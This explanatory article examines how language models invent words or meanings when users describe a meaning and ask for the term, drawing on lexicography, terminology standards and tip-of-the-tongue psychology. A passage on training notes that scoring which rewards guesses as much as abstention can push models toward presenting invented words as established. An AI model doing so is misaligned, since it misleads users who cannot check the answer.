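# Fabrication when a user describes a meaning and asks a language model for the word

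## What is a reverse lookup query, and what counts as fabrication?

A reverse lookup query (reverse query for short) is a question that gives a meaning and asks for the term, such as "What is the word for the plastic tip of a shoelace?" (*aglet*). A forward query gives the term and asks for its meaning, such as "What does *aglet* mean?" Ordinary dictionaries are suited to forward queries because they list entries by headword. Someone who knows the meaning but not the word can consult a thesaurus or ask a well-read friend or, increasingly, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

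Language models sometimes make up answers to both kinds of question, giving a meaning for a word that does not exist in reply to a forward query, or a word for a meaning that has none in reply to a reverse query. People who make reverse queries often have trouble spotting a made-up answer, so it is worth knowing whether these queries produce more of them, and in a more confident tone. Someone with the word on the tip of the tongue will usually recognise it, but someone who never knew it can judge only from the reply.

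Software for reverse queries is older than chatbots. Hill, Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary*, built a reverse dictionary, a system that returns words for a description. Given "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa", it should return *giraffe*. Descriptions can be much vaguer. For an activity that takes strength and determination, the commercial site OneLook returned *exercise* and *work*. Unlike language models, these systems rank the words in a fixed list, so they can put the wrong word first but cannot output a word that isn't on the list.

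### Four situations behind the same question

The question "What is the word for X?" implies that a word exists, and usually that there is only one. This is sometimes true, as with the shoelace query, which has one established term. An established term is a word or fixed phrase that a language community or a field already uses for a given meaning.

Sometimes several established terms fit a description. Americans call long, thin pieces of deep-fried potato *French fries*, and Britons call them *chips*. A bad smell can be a *stench*, a *stink* or a *reek*, depending on the tone the user wants.

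Sometimes the language has no established term for the meaning described, which linguists call a lexical gap. English, for example, has no everyday word for the parents of your child's husband or wife, whom Spanish speakers call *consuegros*.

Sometimes the description itself is wrong. "The fear of heights that makes the room spin" combines acrophobia, the fear, with vertigo, the spinning sensation, so no single word can be right. But a description with a mistake in it can still identify one word. Anyone who asks for "the eight-legged insect that spins webs" wants the word *spider*, perhaps with a short note that spiders aren't insects.

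The person asking often cannot tell which of these situations applies, and other people find it hard too. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, assembled 2,406 pairs of definitions and words in English and Chinese, and used a language model to judge, among other things, whether each definition fits one word or several. Three graduate annotators then audited 210 items. Their majority verdict matched the model's on 92–96% of decisions about synonyms and paraphrases, but on only 66% of decisions about uniqueness. Hill and colleagues faced the same difficulty when collecting descriptions. They had native speakers describe common words in a sentence, asked two other people which words fitted, and sent the description back for rewriting if neither gave the target word. Nobody checks the queries that people type into a chatbot this way, so unclear descriptions and descriptions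 that fit several words are probably more common there than in test sets.

Most of this has a rough counterpart in research on unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that lack a needed detail, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Queries about a lexical gap and queries that mix two concepts both rest on a false premise. A query with several good answers resembles a question that lacks a detail, but only loosely, because the model can answer by giving several words.

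### Seven answers to one query

A model can respond to the shoelace query in seven ways. The replies in the table are constructed, and *cordicule* is a made-up word.

| Type of answer | Constructed reply | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|
| Right term | "An aglet." | No |
| Misnaming | "A ferrule." | No, but wrong |
| Invention | "A cordicule." | Yes |
| List of candidates | "Probably *aglet*. *Ferrule* is close, but belongs to sticks and tubes." | No, if every word on it is real and has the sense given |
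| Descriptive phrase | "You can just say 'the end of the lace'." | No |
| Labelled coinage | "I don't know a word for it. You could coin one: *cordicule*." | No |
| Abstention | "I don't know the word for that." | No |

From here on, fabrication means presenting an invented term, or an invented meaning for a term, as established. The invention and the labelled coinage in the table are the same word, but the label lets the user know that the word is new, so they won't expect a shoe manufacturer to recognize it.

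Misnaming, where the model gives a real word for the wrong meaning, is hard to classify. *Ferrule* is a real word for a metal ring or cap that strengthens the end of a stick or tube. If the model wrongly replies "A ferrule" and nothing more, the user can find the error in a dictionary. But if the reply adds "from an Old French word for the end of a lace", the model has made up a history, because there was no such French word. It has also invented a meaning for *ferrule* and presented it as established.

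The distinction between a bare wrong word and a wrong word with an added etymology is partly a convention, since the bare reply already implies that *ferrule* means the tip of a shoelace. It is still useful because a bare wrong word may just be close to the right one, whereas the etymology is new content without any source. The addition also gives users less reason to check a dictionary, which is their best defence, because they have just seen a definition that matches their question.

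Published classifications of hallucination, the usual name for false or unsupported output from a language model, make about the same distinction. *HAD* (2025) separates text that contradicts established knowledge, for instance because the model recalls a fact wrongly, from fabricated text, and its examples of fabricated entities include made-up concepts and names. *Cordicule* is a fabrication in this sense, while the bare *ferrule* is closer to a recall error. *HAD* also counts as fabrication a type of error that introduces no new entity, which would fit a real word given a false history. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, likewise distinguishes contradictions of known facts from factual-looking statements that no real-world evidence can confirm.

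The broader term "hallucination" does not distinguish these cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, and mentions a common alternative definition, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Under the first definition, *ferrule* and *cordicule* both count, so a hallucination rate (the share of test answers that a study counts as hallucinated) can combine misnaming and invention. Under the second, even the labelled coinage might count, although nothing in it is false. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the study used.

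Saying "English has no word for that" differs from abstaining with "I don't know the word for that" because it makes a claim about English. For the tip of a shoelace, that claim is false, though the model has fabricated nothing. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as refusing to answer definitively, so a list of candidates with no favourite might also qualify. None of the seven types is good or bad in every situation. Abstention is a poor answer to the shoelace query but a reasonable one to a query about the parents of a son-in-law, although a descriptive phrase, or the Spanish word identified as Spanish, would be better still.

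### How a model puts a word together

A language model produces text in tokens. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) explains that a token is typically a word or a piece of a word: *apple* may be one token, while *unbelievable* may be split into *un*, *believ* and *able*. Developers fix the full set of tokens, called the vocabulary, before they train the model. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

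A common way to produce the pieces is byte pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted from data compression in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure splits all words into single characters, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, for as many merges as the developer chooses. In their toy example, the dictionary contains *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. Four merges produce, among other symbols, *low* and a word-final *er*, which together spell *lower*, a word that is not in the dictionary. Sennrich and his co-authors wanted this ability for machine translation because translators constantly meet compounds and names that no word list contains.

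The same property lets a model output a word that nobody has used. Suppose that, after "The plastic tip of a shoelace is called a", a model gives the piece *cord* a probability of 0.2, then *ic* 0.3, then *ule* 0.9. (The numbers and the split are invented.) The probability of the whole word is their product:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054

It would appear in about one reply in twenty. Each piece plausibly continues the one before, and no step compares the finished string with a list of existing words.

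Sampling picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same query can return different words on different tries. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. With the numbers above, greedy decoding could produce *cordicule* only if no other first piece had a probability higher than 0.2.

The probabilities come from two broad stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the sentence about the quick brown fox as an example. Given the words up to *fox*, training adjusts the model so that *jumps* becomes more probable. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of good example answers, and then often with rewards. People or another program score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers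 more probable, so it matters what the scores favour. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, answering *cordicule* scores no worse than abstaining, and a guess might turn out to be right.

Models have been coining words for years. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) searched the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found many words absent from its training text, such as *IKEA-ness* and *Brazilianisms*. By their count, 96% of the new words were well formed, against 99% of the new words in comparable human writing. GPT-2 did less well at giving its new words sensible meanings. Quotation marks can hint that a word is coined, and GPT-2 put them around about 1.9% of its new words,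 against 0.15% of its words overall, which is close to the human pattern.

Later models coin words more skillfully. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) gave 21 models the building blocks of recent Korean words and asked for the finished words. Each model was tested only on words it had failed to define. In 63% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced exactly the form that Korean speakers had coined. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) finds that GPT-4o tends to coin slang whose parts add up to the meaning, while people's slang is more playful. An invented answer to a reverse query may therefore look more like the proper word than many real words do, such as *aglet*, whose form doesn't suggest a shoelace.

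A language model's training data can lack real words and contain forms that are not words. McCoy and colleagues checked the 92 basic irregular verbs of English and found the wrong regular form of every one, such as *teached*, in GPT-2's training text. The test for invention therefore has to be attestation, the evidence of real use by which lexicographers decide that a word exists, rather than absence from the training data.

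### Three senses of "confident"

Confidence can mean three things here. The first is unhedged wording, as in "It's a cordicule", which has no *probably* or *I think*. The second is stated confidence, such as the 80% a model might output when a user asks how likely its answer is to be right. The third is a number a researcher computes without asking the model for one, either from the token probabilities or by running the query many times and counting how often the same answer comes back.

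An invented word is still a fabrication when the model hedges. "I think it may be called a cordicule" expresses doubt that *cordicule* is the right word but still implies that the word exists.

These signals often disagree. They are usually judged by calibration error, the average gap between the confidence a signal indicates and how often the answers are right. If a model states 90% confidence on a batch of questions and gets 60% of them right, the gap for that batch is 0.3. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the signals in 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, across seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the smallest error, followed by agreement across ten samples, hedged wording, and stated percentages. When the researchers removed the answer options and had a few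 mid-sized models answer in free text, token probability did worse than hedged wording, with an error of 0.537 against 0.490, though both are poor. They suggest this is because in free text the token probability partly measures how fluent the wording is, and a reverse query normally calls for free text.

The percentages a model states are not always the least accurate measure of its confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and measured an error of 0.289 for its stated percentages and 0.484 for the confidence expressed in its wording. On NQ-Open, an easier set, the wording had the lower error, at 0.254 against 0.322. A measure based on repeated sampling had a lower error than either on both sets.

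Xia and colleagues tested reverse queries on open-weight Qwen and Llama models. The models' stated confidence separated successful from failed naming no better than chance, while every signal the researchers computed from the models did separate them. Computed signals can still mislead in individual cases. When the researchers described the belief that countries should run their foreign affairs without consulting others, Qwen2.5-72B answered *isolationism* in all 21 attempts, but the target was *unilateralism*. A confidence measure based on agreement between attempts would have scored this wrong answer as certain.

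The opposite happens when several words fit. If a model spreads its probability evenly over *stench*, *stink* and *reek*, no word gets more than a third. That low probability looks like uncertainty, even though all three words are good answers.

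## How do lexicographers get from a meaning to a word?

Lexicographers, who write dictionaries, worked on finding words from meanings long before programmers did. Linguists call going from a concept to its name onomasiology, and going from a word to its meaning, as an ordinary dictionary does, semasiology. The linguist Christian Lehmann points out that one half of a bilingual dictionary is essentially onomasiological. A French speaker who looks up *lacet* in a French–English dictionary already knows the meaning and wants the English name, *shoelace*.

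### Dictionaries arranged by meaning

The best-known onomasiological work in English is Peter Mark Roget's *Thesaurus of English Words and Phrases* (1852). Roget grouped words under headings for ideas, beginning with "Existence", and gave no definitions. Readers usually start from the index, so they must think of a word close to the one they want, and then recognise the right one on the page. A thesaurus entry for *doctor*, for example, may list *scholar* and *sage* as well as *physician*, *surgeon* and *healer*.

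Other editors of conceptual dictionaries, which group words by concept, tried different arrangements. Visual dictionaries label drawings, so a reader can find a picture of a shoe and follow the line from the end of the lace to its name. *Bernstein's Reverse Dictionary* (1975) is an alphabetical list of short definitions, each followed by a word. Its readers have to guess how Theodore Bernstein phrased a definition, since the tip of a shoelace could be listed under *tip*, *end*, *lace* or *shoelace*.

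A search system can take over some of that guessing. In *Natural Language Searching in Onomasiological Dictionaries*, Sierra (2008) describes one he had designed with a colleague, McNaught. Users describe the concept in their own words, and the system shows them the probable terms, with extra information to help them pick one. Sierra expects several terms because people's descriptions leave things out. For example, "strong winds" gives only two properties, and in weather vocabulary it fits *gale*, *tornado*, *hurricane* and *typhoon* equally well.

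Small changes to a description can matter a great deal. Sierra starts from a definition of *barometer* and changes one word at a time:

| Description | Word |
|---|---|
| A device to measure air pressure | barometer |
| A **unit** to measure air pressure | millibar, inch |
| A device to **provide** air pressure | air scoop |
| A device to measure **blood** pressure | sphygmomanometer |
| A device to measure air **humidity** | hygrometer |

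Other changes in wording leave the answer the same. A listener who hears "that which determines air pressure" can still tell that the speaker means a barometer, so the system has to accept *determines* in place of *measures* but reject *provides*.

To see how people describe things, Sierra asked twenty undergraduates to describe five words each, then swapped the sheets so that other students could write down the word being described. All ten students who described a lemon called it yellow and nine mentioned citrus, but only one mentioned its oval shape. In an earlier study by Wiegand, a hundred students had rated "oval" a good property for describing a lemon, and "yellow" and "citrus fruit" only middling. One of Sierra's students described a bench as just "a type of chair". Sierra says twenty students are too few for statistics, but he found that none of the existing methods for breaking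 meanings into features predicted what even this small group would write. People who make reverse queries are unlikely to phrase them like dictionary definitions.

### How terminologists match a term to a concept

Terminologists, who compile the vocabulary of specialised fields, settle the meaning before they look for a name. Kernerman and colleagues (2026) write that lexicography deals with words, while terminology aims to identify concepts. The common reference for terminology work is ISO 704, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Its current edition, *Terminology work* (2022), lists the main activities in order. Terminologists identify concepts and the relations between them, define the concepts, and then assign designations, ISO's word for terms, names and symbols.

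A companion standard, ISO's *Terminology work and terminology science* (2019), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge created by a unique combination of characteristics. A delimiting characteristic separates a concept from related concepts, as back support separates a chair from a stool. A good definition gives the next broader concept and then the delimiting characteristics. For example, an optical mouse is a computer mouse that detects movement with light sensors, whereas a mechanical mouse uses rollers and a ball.

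The method would keep someone from calling the tip of a shoelace a *ferrule*, because they would already have written down that an aglet goes on a lace and a ferrule on a stick.

Once the concept is settled, the terminologist looks for its name. ISO's *Terminology work* (2009), the previous edition of the standard, tells terminologists to check whether a term already exists before creating one, and not to change a widely used term, even a badly formed one, without compelling reasons.

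When several terms name the same concept, the committee marks one as preferred, may accept others as admitted, and labels those it rejects as deprecated. ISO calls *fireproof* misleading and considers *fire-resistant* more precise. It deprecates *load* as a synonym of *force* but keeps it for the application of a force. A deprecated term is still a real word that people use, so a reader who comes across it needs the label. A thesaurus usually doesn't explain such differences.

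### How editors decide that a word exists

These works contain an invented word only if an editor has let one in. Editors guard against this by asking for attestation. Those at the American publisher Merriam-Webster read widely and have collected nearly 17 million citations, each an example of a word with its context and source. Merriam-Webster's *How a Word Gets Into the Dictionary* gives three criteria for a new entry: people must use the word frequently over time, across regions or industries, and meaningfully. The last criterion rules out the word people call the "longest word in the dictionary", because people mention it only as an example of a very long word.

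No fixed number of citations is enough to get a word into a dictionary. Merriam-Webster gives the example of *AIDS*, which its editors judged to be firmly established after a relatively short time in the 1980s. Smaller dictionaries are more selective because they have less space. *How New Words Get Added To Dictionary.com* lists similar criteria: widespread use, an agreed meaning, staying power and usefulness.

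A word can exist without passing these tests, which are only for entry into a general dictionary. Merriam-Webster calls the words it leaves out "still real words", and many of them are used only in one region, profession or family. A word's absence from the dictionary therefore doesn't show that a language model made it up. Checking requires looking for people who use the word, if necessary in the publications of a single trade.

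Ostroški Anić, Vezzani and colleagues (2026), in *From detection to standardization*, explain that lexicographers typically rely on frequency to distinguish a new word from one person's creativity. For terminologists, a new concept in a specialised field is reason enough to record its term, even if few texts contain it. They then need experts in the field to confirm the concept, since the texts alone provide little evidence.

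Kallas, Koppel and colleagues (2025), in *Neology in Practice*, surveyed people who work on new words. Of the 41 lexicographers who answered a question about corpora (large searchable collections of text), 88% used them. Web corpora were the most common kind (78%). Only 14% used spoken corpora, so words that people say but seldom write may rarely appear in the corpora lexicographers use. Of 40 lexicographers, 63% also took suggestions from the public. None of the lexicographers or terminologists relied on automatic extraction without a person editing the results.

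Web text may become less reliable evidence that a word is in use, because a chatbot's invention will start to look like a real word if people copy it onto enough websites. Kernerman and Heylen (2026), introducing a collection of papers on new words, mention research on choosing candidate words that takes account of AI-generated ones.

When the checks fail, a dictionary can include a ghost word, an entry for a word that nobody uses. In 1934, *Webster's New International Dictionary* listed *dord* as a noun meaning density. A slip in the editors' files had given "D or d" as the abbreviation of *density*, and someone mistook the letters for a word. Five years later an editor noticed that the entry had no etymology and traced the mistake.

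The second case was deliberate. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* of 2001 included *esquivalience*, which it defined as the wilful avoidance of one's official duties. The editors had made the word up so that if it appeared in another dictionary, they would know somebody had copied theirs.

Both entries looked like their neighbours, so readers had no reason to doubt them. Counting web search results would make both words look real, because many people have since written *dord* and *esquivalience*, mostly to tell these stories. Someone has to read the examples to see whether the writers use the word or only mention it.

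### Meanings that have no word

Sometimes a search for a term finds nothing because the language has no word for that meaning, which is called a lexical gap. Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022), in *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, point out that people notice these gaps only when they compare languages. Many of the gaps are in family terms. Japanese has *ani* for an older brother and *otōto* for a younger one, while English has no single word for either. Many languages also have no direct equivalent of the English word *brother*.

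Most multilingual databases handle lexical gaps badly. They tend to leave out words that have no equivalent in another language, or link them to approximate translations (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026, *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*). An empty cell may therefore mean either that the language has no word for the meaning or that the compilers have not got to it yet.

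The Universal Knowledge Core removes this ambiguity by recording the gap itself. Bella, Byambadorj and colleagues (2022) describe it as a lexical database that covers over two thousand languages and focuses on how they differ. Khishigsuren and colleagues inferred gaps semi-automatically from what typologists, who compare the structures of languages, already knew about kinship. For 198 kinship concepts, they published 1,911 words and 37,370 gaps in 699 languages. Khalilia, Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects*, asked native speakers and language experts instead. They collected 223 kin terms and 1,619 gaps in seven Arabic dialects and three Indonesian languages, and added them to the Universal Knowledge Core.

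A record that a language lacks a word for a meaning is evidence that no such word exists. Without that record, a careful lexicographer can only report having found no word.

Kinship suits this kind of work because a few clear features, such as sex, generation and side of the family, define its concepts. Researchers can list the possible meanings in advance and check them off. They can't do this for emotions because psychologists disagree about how to classify them. Jung and colleagues therefore looked for a method that needs only lists of words and a language model.

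They took emotion adjectives from a hand-made Korean–English dataset that marks gaps, words with no equivalent in the other language. These were 209 Korean words with an English equivalent and 19 without, and 235 English words with a Korean equivalent and 27 without. They put each word into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and ran it through models trained only on Korean and English. They then extracted each word's embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words with similar meanings, and measured how close it was to its nearest neighbour in the other language. Gap words should be farther from their nearest neighbours than words with good translations are.

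Some words are close to almost everything, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this:

CSLS(*x*, *y*) = 2 cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

Here cos(*x*, *y*) is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and *r* is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. If *y* is close to every Korean word, *r*(*y*) is large, which lowers the score.

The researchers repeated this in 4,000 embedding spaces per direction, varying the model, the layer, the mathematical treatment and the split of the data. Gap words had the weaker matches in 94% of the spaces from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean. All these spaces reuse the same 46 gap words, so the percentages show that the result holds across these technical choices, but not that it would hold for other vocabulary.

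Next, they trained a simple classifier to estimate how likely each word was to be a gap. Given a random gap word and a random ordinary word, it gave the gap word the higher probability about 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English, where guessing would give 50%. At a probability cut-off of 0.5, it found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. It missed the English word *lovesick* and the Korean word *gigomanjanghada*, which has two senses, to be enraged and to be in one's glory, only one of which lacks an English word.

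The classifier's precision was only moderate, so it also flagged words that do have a translation. Jung and colleagues therefore propose using it to shorten the list that bilingual experts must check. They have tested it on only one pair of languages and one domain. It would also be hard to apply to reverse queries, because it starts from a word in another language and a user may describe a feeling that no language has named.

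Researchers also disagree about what counts as a gap. Jung and colleagues count a concept as a gap if the target language has no single word for it, even if speakers have a standard phrase. Others count it only if the language has no lexical unit for it, and they include fixed phrases among lexical units. Loterre, a French terminology collection, quotes a definition of this kind from Bentivogli and Pianta in its entry for *lexical gap*. Suppose another language has one word for a list of things a person wants to do before dying. English would have a gap there under the first definition but not the second, because *bucket list* is a fixed phrase.

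The strict definition is easier to apply, which is why Jung and colleagues chose it. With the broad one, researchers have to judge which phrases are conventional, and it is hard to say whether *older brother* is a fixed expression or just an adjective and a noun. But someone who asks a chatbot for "the word" would be glad to get *bucket list*. A test using the strict definition could reward a model for replying that English has no word, even when a good answer exists. ISO avoids the problem by allowing a term to have several words, as *torque wrench* does.

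### Answering when no word exists

When a meaning has no word, one option for lexicographers and terminologists is to offer a near term and explain how it differs. *Representing Interlingual Meaning in Lexical Databases* (2023) recommends that a database mark the gap and suggest suitable broader terms. For the parents of a child's husband or wife, the broader term is *in-laws*. That term also covers the relatives of the speaker's own spouse, and an answer that didn't mention this would come close to giving the wrong word.

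A phrase such as "my son-in-law's parents" is exact and needs no explanation, but its length is a nuisance in a text that uses it on every page. ISO considers undue length a serious shortcoming in a term, though it acknowledges that short terms are often less precise and less transparent.

Another option is to borrow a word. English speakers have used the German *Schadenfreude*, joy at someone else's misfortune, for so long that English dictionaries list it, though Jung and colleagues give it as a famous example of a gap. Loanwords can be awkward, however. Karsch, writing for the American Translators Association (2020), recalls that German computer specialists who had borrowed *upload* could not agree whether its past participle was *upgeloaded* or *geuploaded*. In a 2004 survey, they voted to replace the verb with the German *hochladen*. ISO also prefers native expressions to loans. A foreign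 word may work very well in a single conversation, as long as the user learns which language it comes from.

Finally, someone can coin a word. The 2009 edition of the ISO standard gives seven principles. A new term should be transparent, consistent with related terms, appropriate, concise, easy to build further words from, correct in its grammar and sounds, and native where possible. Karsch uses the same list to judge existing terms and finds that most of them violate at least one principle. The name of the fruit-fly gene *Cheap Date* isn't transparent, because even a geneticist couldn't guess from it that flies with a mutation in the gene are susceptible to alcohol. If shoelace tips had no name, *lace tip* would be a more transparent choice than *cordicule*.

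A coinage, however well made, is only a proposal until people use it. ISO requires subject specialists to accept and use a term before it can be the preferred one. Merriam-Webster similarly advises anyone with a newly invented word to start using it and see whether other people pick it up, rather than write to the editors about it.

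## What happens when people have the meaning but not the word?

People who have a meaning but not the word usually search their memory before they ask a dictionary or a chatbot. Sometimes they get stuck in a tip-of-the-tongue state, where they feel sure they know the word but cannot produce it. Adults have one about once a week, and older adults have them more often, according to *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991). Psychologists study the state mostly by reading people definitions and asking for the words. These experiments are reverse queries answered by people, and researchers have since used the same design with language models.

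### An experiment with rare words

Roger Brown and David McNeill ran the first experiment on the tip-of-the-tongue state, reported in *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966). They read the definitions of 49 uncommon words, such as *nepotism*, *ambergris* and *sampan*, to 56 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. They picked words that the students would probably recognise but seldom use.

Students who knew the word at once waited, as did those who had no idea. Anyone who felt that the word was about to come back raised a hand and filled in a sheet. They guessed the word's first letter and number of syllables, and listed any other words that came to mind, separating those that sounded like the missing word from those with a similar meaning. Brown and McNeill then read out the word, and the students marked whether it was the one they had been looking for.

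Students raised their hands 360 times, in about 13% of all attempts. In 233 cases they recognised the word or had already found the one they were looking for, so the researchers could check their guesses. In the other 127 they rejected the word and never came up with another.

Students trying to think of *sampan*, a flat-bottomed boat, wrote down *Saipan*, *Siam* and *sarong* as words with a similar sound, and *barge*, *houseboat* and *junk* as words with a similar meaning. They also wrote *sanching* and *sympoon*, which aren't words. This wasn't fabrication, because the students only claimed that these sounded like the word they wanted.

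| Match with the missing word | Direct guesses | Words of similar sound | Words of similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of syllables | 57% | 48% | 20% |
| First letter | 57% or 50% | 49% | 8% |

The words of similar meaning roughly indicate how often a match occurs by chance. The first-letter result has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its text gives 57%, but its counts for three kinds of case (58 of 138, 20 of 36 and 39 of 59) add up to 117 of 233, or 50%. Later reviews repeat the 57%.

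Students guessed the first letter more accurately when they were closer to recalling the word. Those who only recognised the experimenters' word when they heard it had guessed correctly 42% of the time. The figure was 56% for those who recalled that word before hearing it, and 66% for those who recalled a different word they had been seeking.

Psychologists call a word available if a person has it stored and some cue can bring it out, and accessible if the person can produce it on demand. Brown and McNeill took their results to mean that a word on the tip of the tongue is available and partly accessible.

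They had no control group, because they never asked students outside the tip-of-the-tongue state to guess. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, made this comparison with another 56 people. According to Alan Brown, people in the state guessed the first letter correctly 71% of the time, against 10% for people who said they didn't know the word. For the number of syllables, the figures were 80% and 38%. The 38% shows how well people can guess from general knowledge, since a medical term, for example, is likely to be longer than the name of an animal.

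A more recent study casts doubt on whether people in a tip-of-the-tongue state have partial knowledge of the word. Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, asked students general knowledge questions with one-word answers. The figures here come from Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion*. In one experiment, students in the state volunteered partial information five times as often as students outside it. Averaged over several experiments, though, their first-letter guesses were right only about 11% of the time in the state, against 8% outside it. They believed the guess was right 58% of the time in the state and 7% of the time outside it.

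Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap between 71% and 11%. Brown and McNeill left out the 127 cases in which a student never identified a target, while a guess about a general knowledge question can only be scored against the correct answer, which the student may never have known. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, add that most earlier studies divided the number of correct guesses by the number of questions, which favours people who guess more often. When Huebert and colleagues divided by the number of guesses instead, the advantage of being in a tip-of-the-tongue state disappeared.

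### Why the word gets stuck

Brown and McNeill used the word *sextant* to explain the tip-of-the-tongue state. Nine students were searching for the word after hearing it defined as a navigational instrument for measuring angles at sea. Brown and McNeill imagined memory as a box of cards, each with a word and its definition, from which a person can pull all the cards on a topic. The definition of *sextant* brings out the cards for *astrolabe*, *compass* and *protractor*, and the person compares the definitions on them with the one they just heard.

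If the *sextant* card is among them, the person has the word. If it is missing and the *compass* card has only a vague definition, *compass* may seem to fit, and the person gives a wrong answer without noticing. If no card fits, the person knows they don't have the word. These outcomes correspond to a chatbot giving the right term, giving the wrong term and declining to answer. None corresponds to a chatbot inventing a word, because a made-up word has no card.

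The tip-of-the-tongue state arises when a person's memory holds the right definition but only part of the word, perhaps an *s* at the start and a *t* at the end. These letters bring to mind *secant* and *sextet*, which the person rejects because their definitions don't fit.

Later researchers disagreed about why the rest of the word fails to appear. One explanation is blocking, in which a wrong word keeps coming to mind and the person has to suppress it before they can recall the right one. In *What Do We Know When We Forget?*, Koriat and Nussinson (2014) describe a version in which a definition activates many words that fit it loosely. These words block the right one but also strengthen the feeling that it is about to come to mind.

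The other explanation, which Deborah Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991 as the transmission deficit model, is a weak link between a word's meaning and its sound. In this model, a speaker first selects a word by its meaning and grammar, then retrieves its sounds. If the connections to the sounds are weak, the speaker can complete the first step but not the second. Consistent with this order, Italian speakers in a tip-of-the-tongue state can often give the grammatical gender of a noun they can't pronounce, a finding cited by Koriat and Nussinson. Burke and colleagues also proposed that these connections weaken with age. When they had people keep diaries for four weeks, younger adults recorded an average of 3.9 tip-of-the-tongue states and older adults 6.6.

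Cueing experiments can help decide between the explanations. If similar words block the target, showing people a similar word should make the target harder to recall. If the target is only weakly connected to its sounds, a word that shares some of those sounds should help.

A 1989 experiment by Gregory Jones, which Alan Brown reviews, seemed to favour blocking. Jones showed people another word along with each definition. They reported a tip-of-the-tongue state for 13% of the definitions when that word sounded like the target, and for 7% when it was unrelated. The similar word may have caused the extra states by blocking a target that the person would otherwise have recalled. But it may also have caused them by bringing someone who would otherwise have recalled nothing closer to the target.

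Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, gave people definitions and measured whether they found the word. They followed each definition with a cue related to the target in sound, a cue related in meaning, or an unrelated cue. Related cues shown right after the definition helped people more than unrelated ones did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that related words block retrieval. Other researchers had already found that giving people the first letter helps them retrieve the word.

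In a later study, James and Burke concluded that people can't assemble the word because the connections between the parts of its sound are too weak, according to Scientific American's *Explaining Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*.

Some evidence still supports blocking. In a diary study by Burke and colleagues, people took longer to find the word when other words kept coming to mind. The other words may have got in the way, or a longer search may turn up more of them. Cleary and Schwartz cite a 2006 study by Kornell and Metcalfe which found that the wrong words are an effect of the state, not its cause. On balance, the evidence favours a weak link over blocking.

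People can also have a word and lack its meaning, as when they meet a half-remembered word in a book. Koriat and Nussinson compare the two situations and argue that what comes to mind depends on what the person is trying to retrieve. In one experiment, Koriat and other colleagues taught people Hebrew translations of made-up "Somali" words. People who had forgotten a translation could still judge better than chance whether it meant something good or bad, strong or weak, active or passive. Their wrong answers also tended to share these qualities with the right ones, such as *happy* for *health*. So people tend to recall fragments of meaning when they fail on a forward query and fragments of sound when they fail on a reverse query.

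This contrast partly reflects how researchers ask the question, since someone who has just heard a definition has no reason to repeat its meaning. In 1973, Yarmey used photographs of famous people as cues instead, and people who couldn't name a face could often give both the first letter of the name and the person's profession.

### Would they know the word if they saw it?

The year before Brown and McNeill's paper, the psychologist J. T. Hart published a study of a related judgement, the feeling of knowing. When people failed to answer a question, Hart asked whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it, and then tested them. Their judgements predicted the results accurately. Alan Brown writes that later studies consistently found the same.

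The feeling of knowing is a judgement people make when a researcher asks whether they would recognise an answer. A tip-of-the-tongue state arises unprompted, and people in it expect to recall the word themselves. When Yaniv and Meyer asked people about both in 1987, some who said that a word wasn't on the tip of their tongue were still fairly sure they would recognise it.

Tip-of-the-tongue states and feelings of knowing both predict later recognition, but far from perfectly. In figures from Scientific American, people picked the correct multiple-choice answer 55% of the time after a tip-of-the-tongue state and 42% of the time without one. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues tested 26 people in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* (2016) and found that the feeling of knowing predicted recognition on only some trials.

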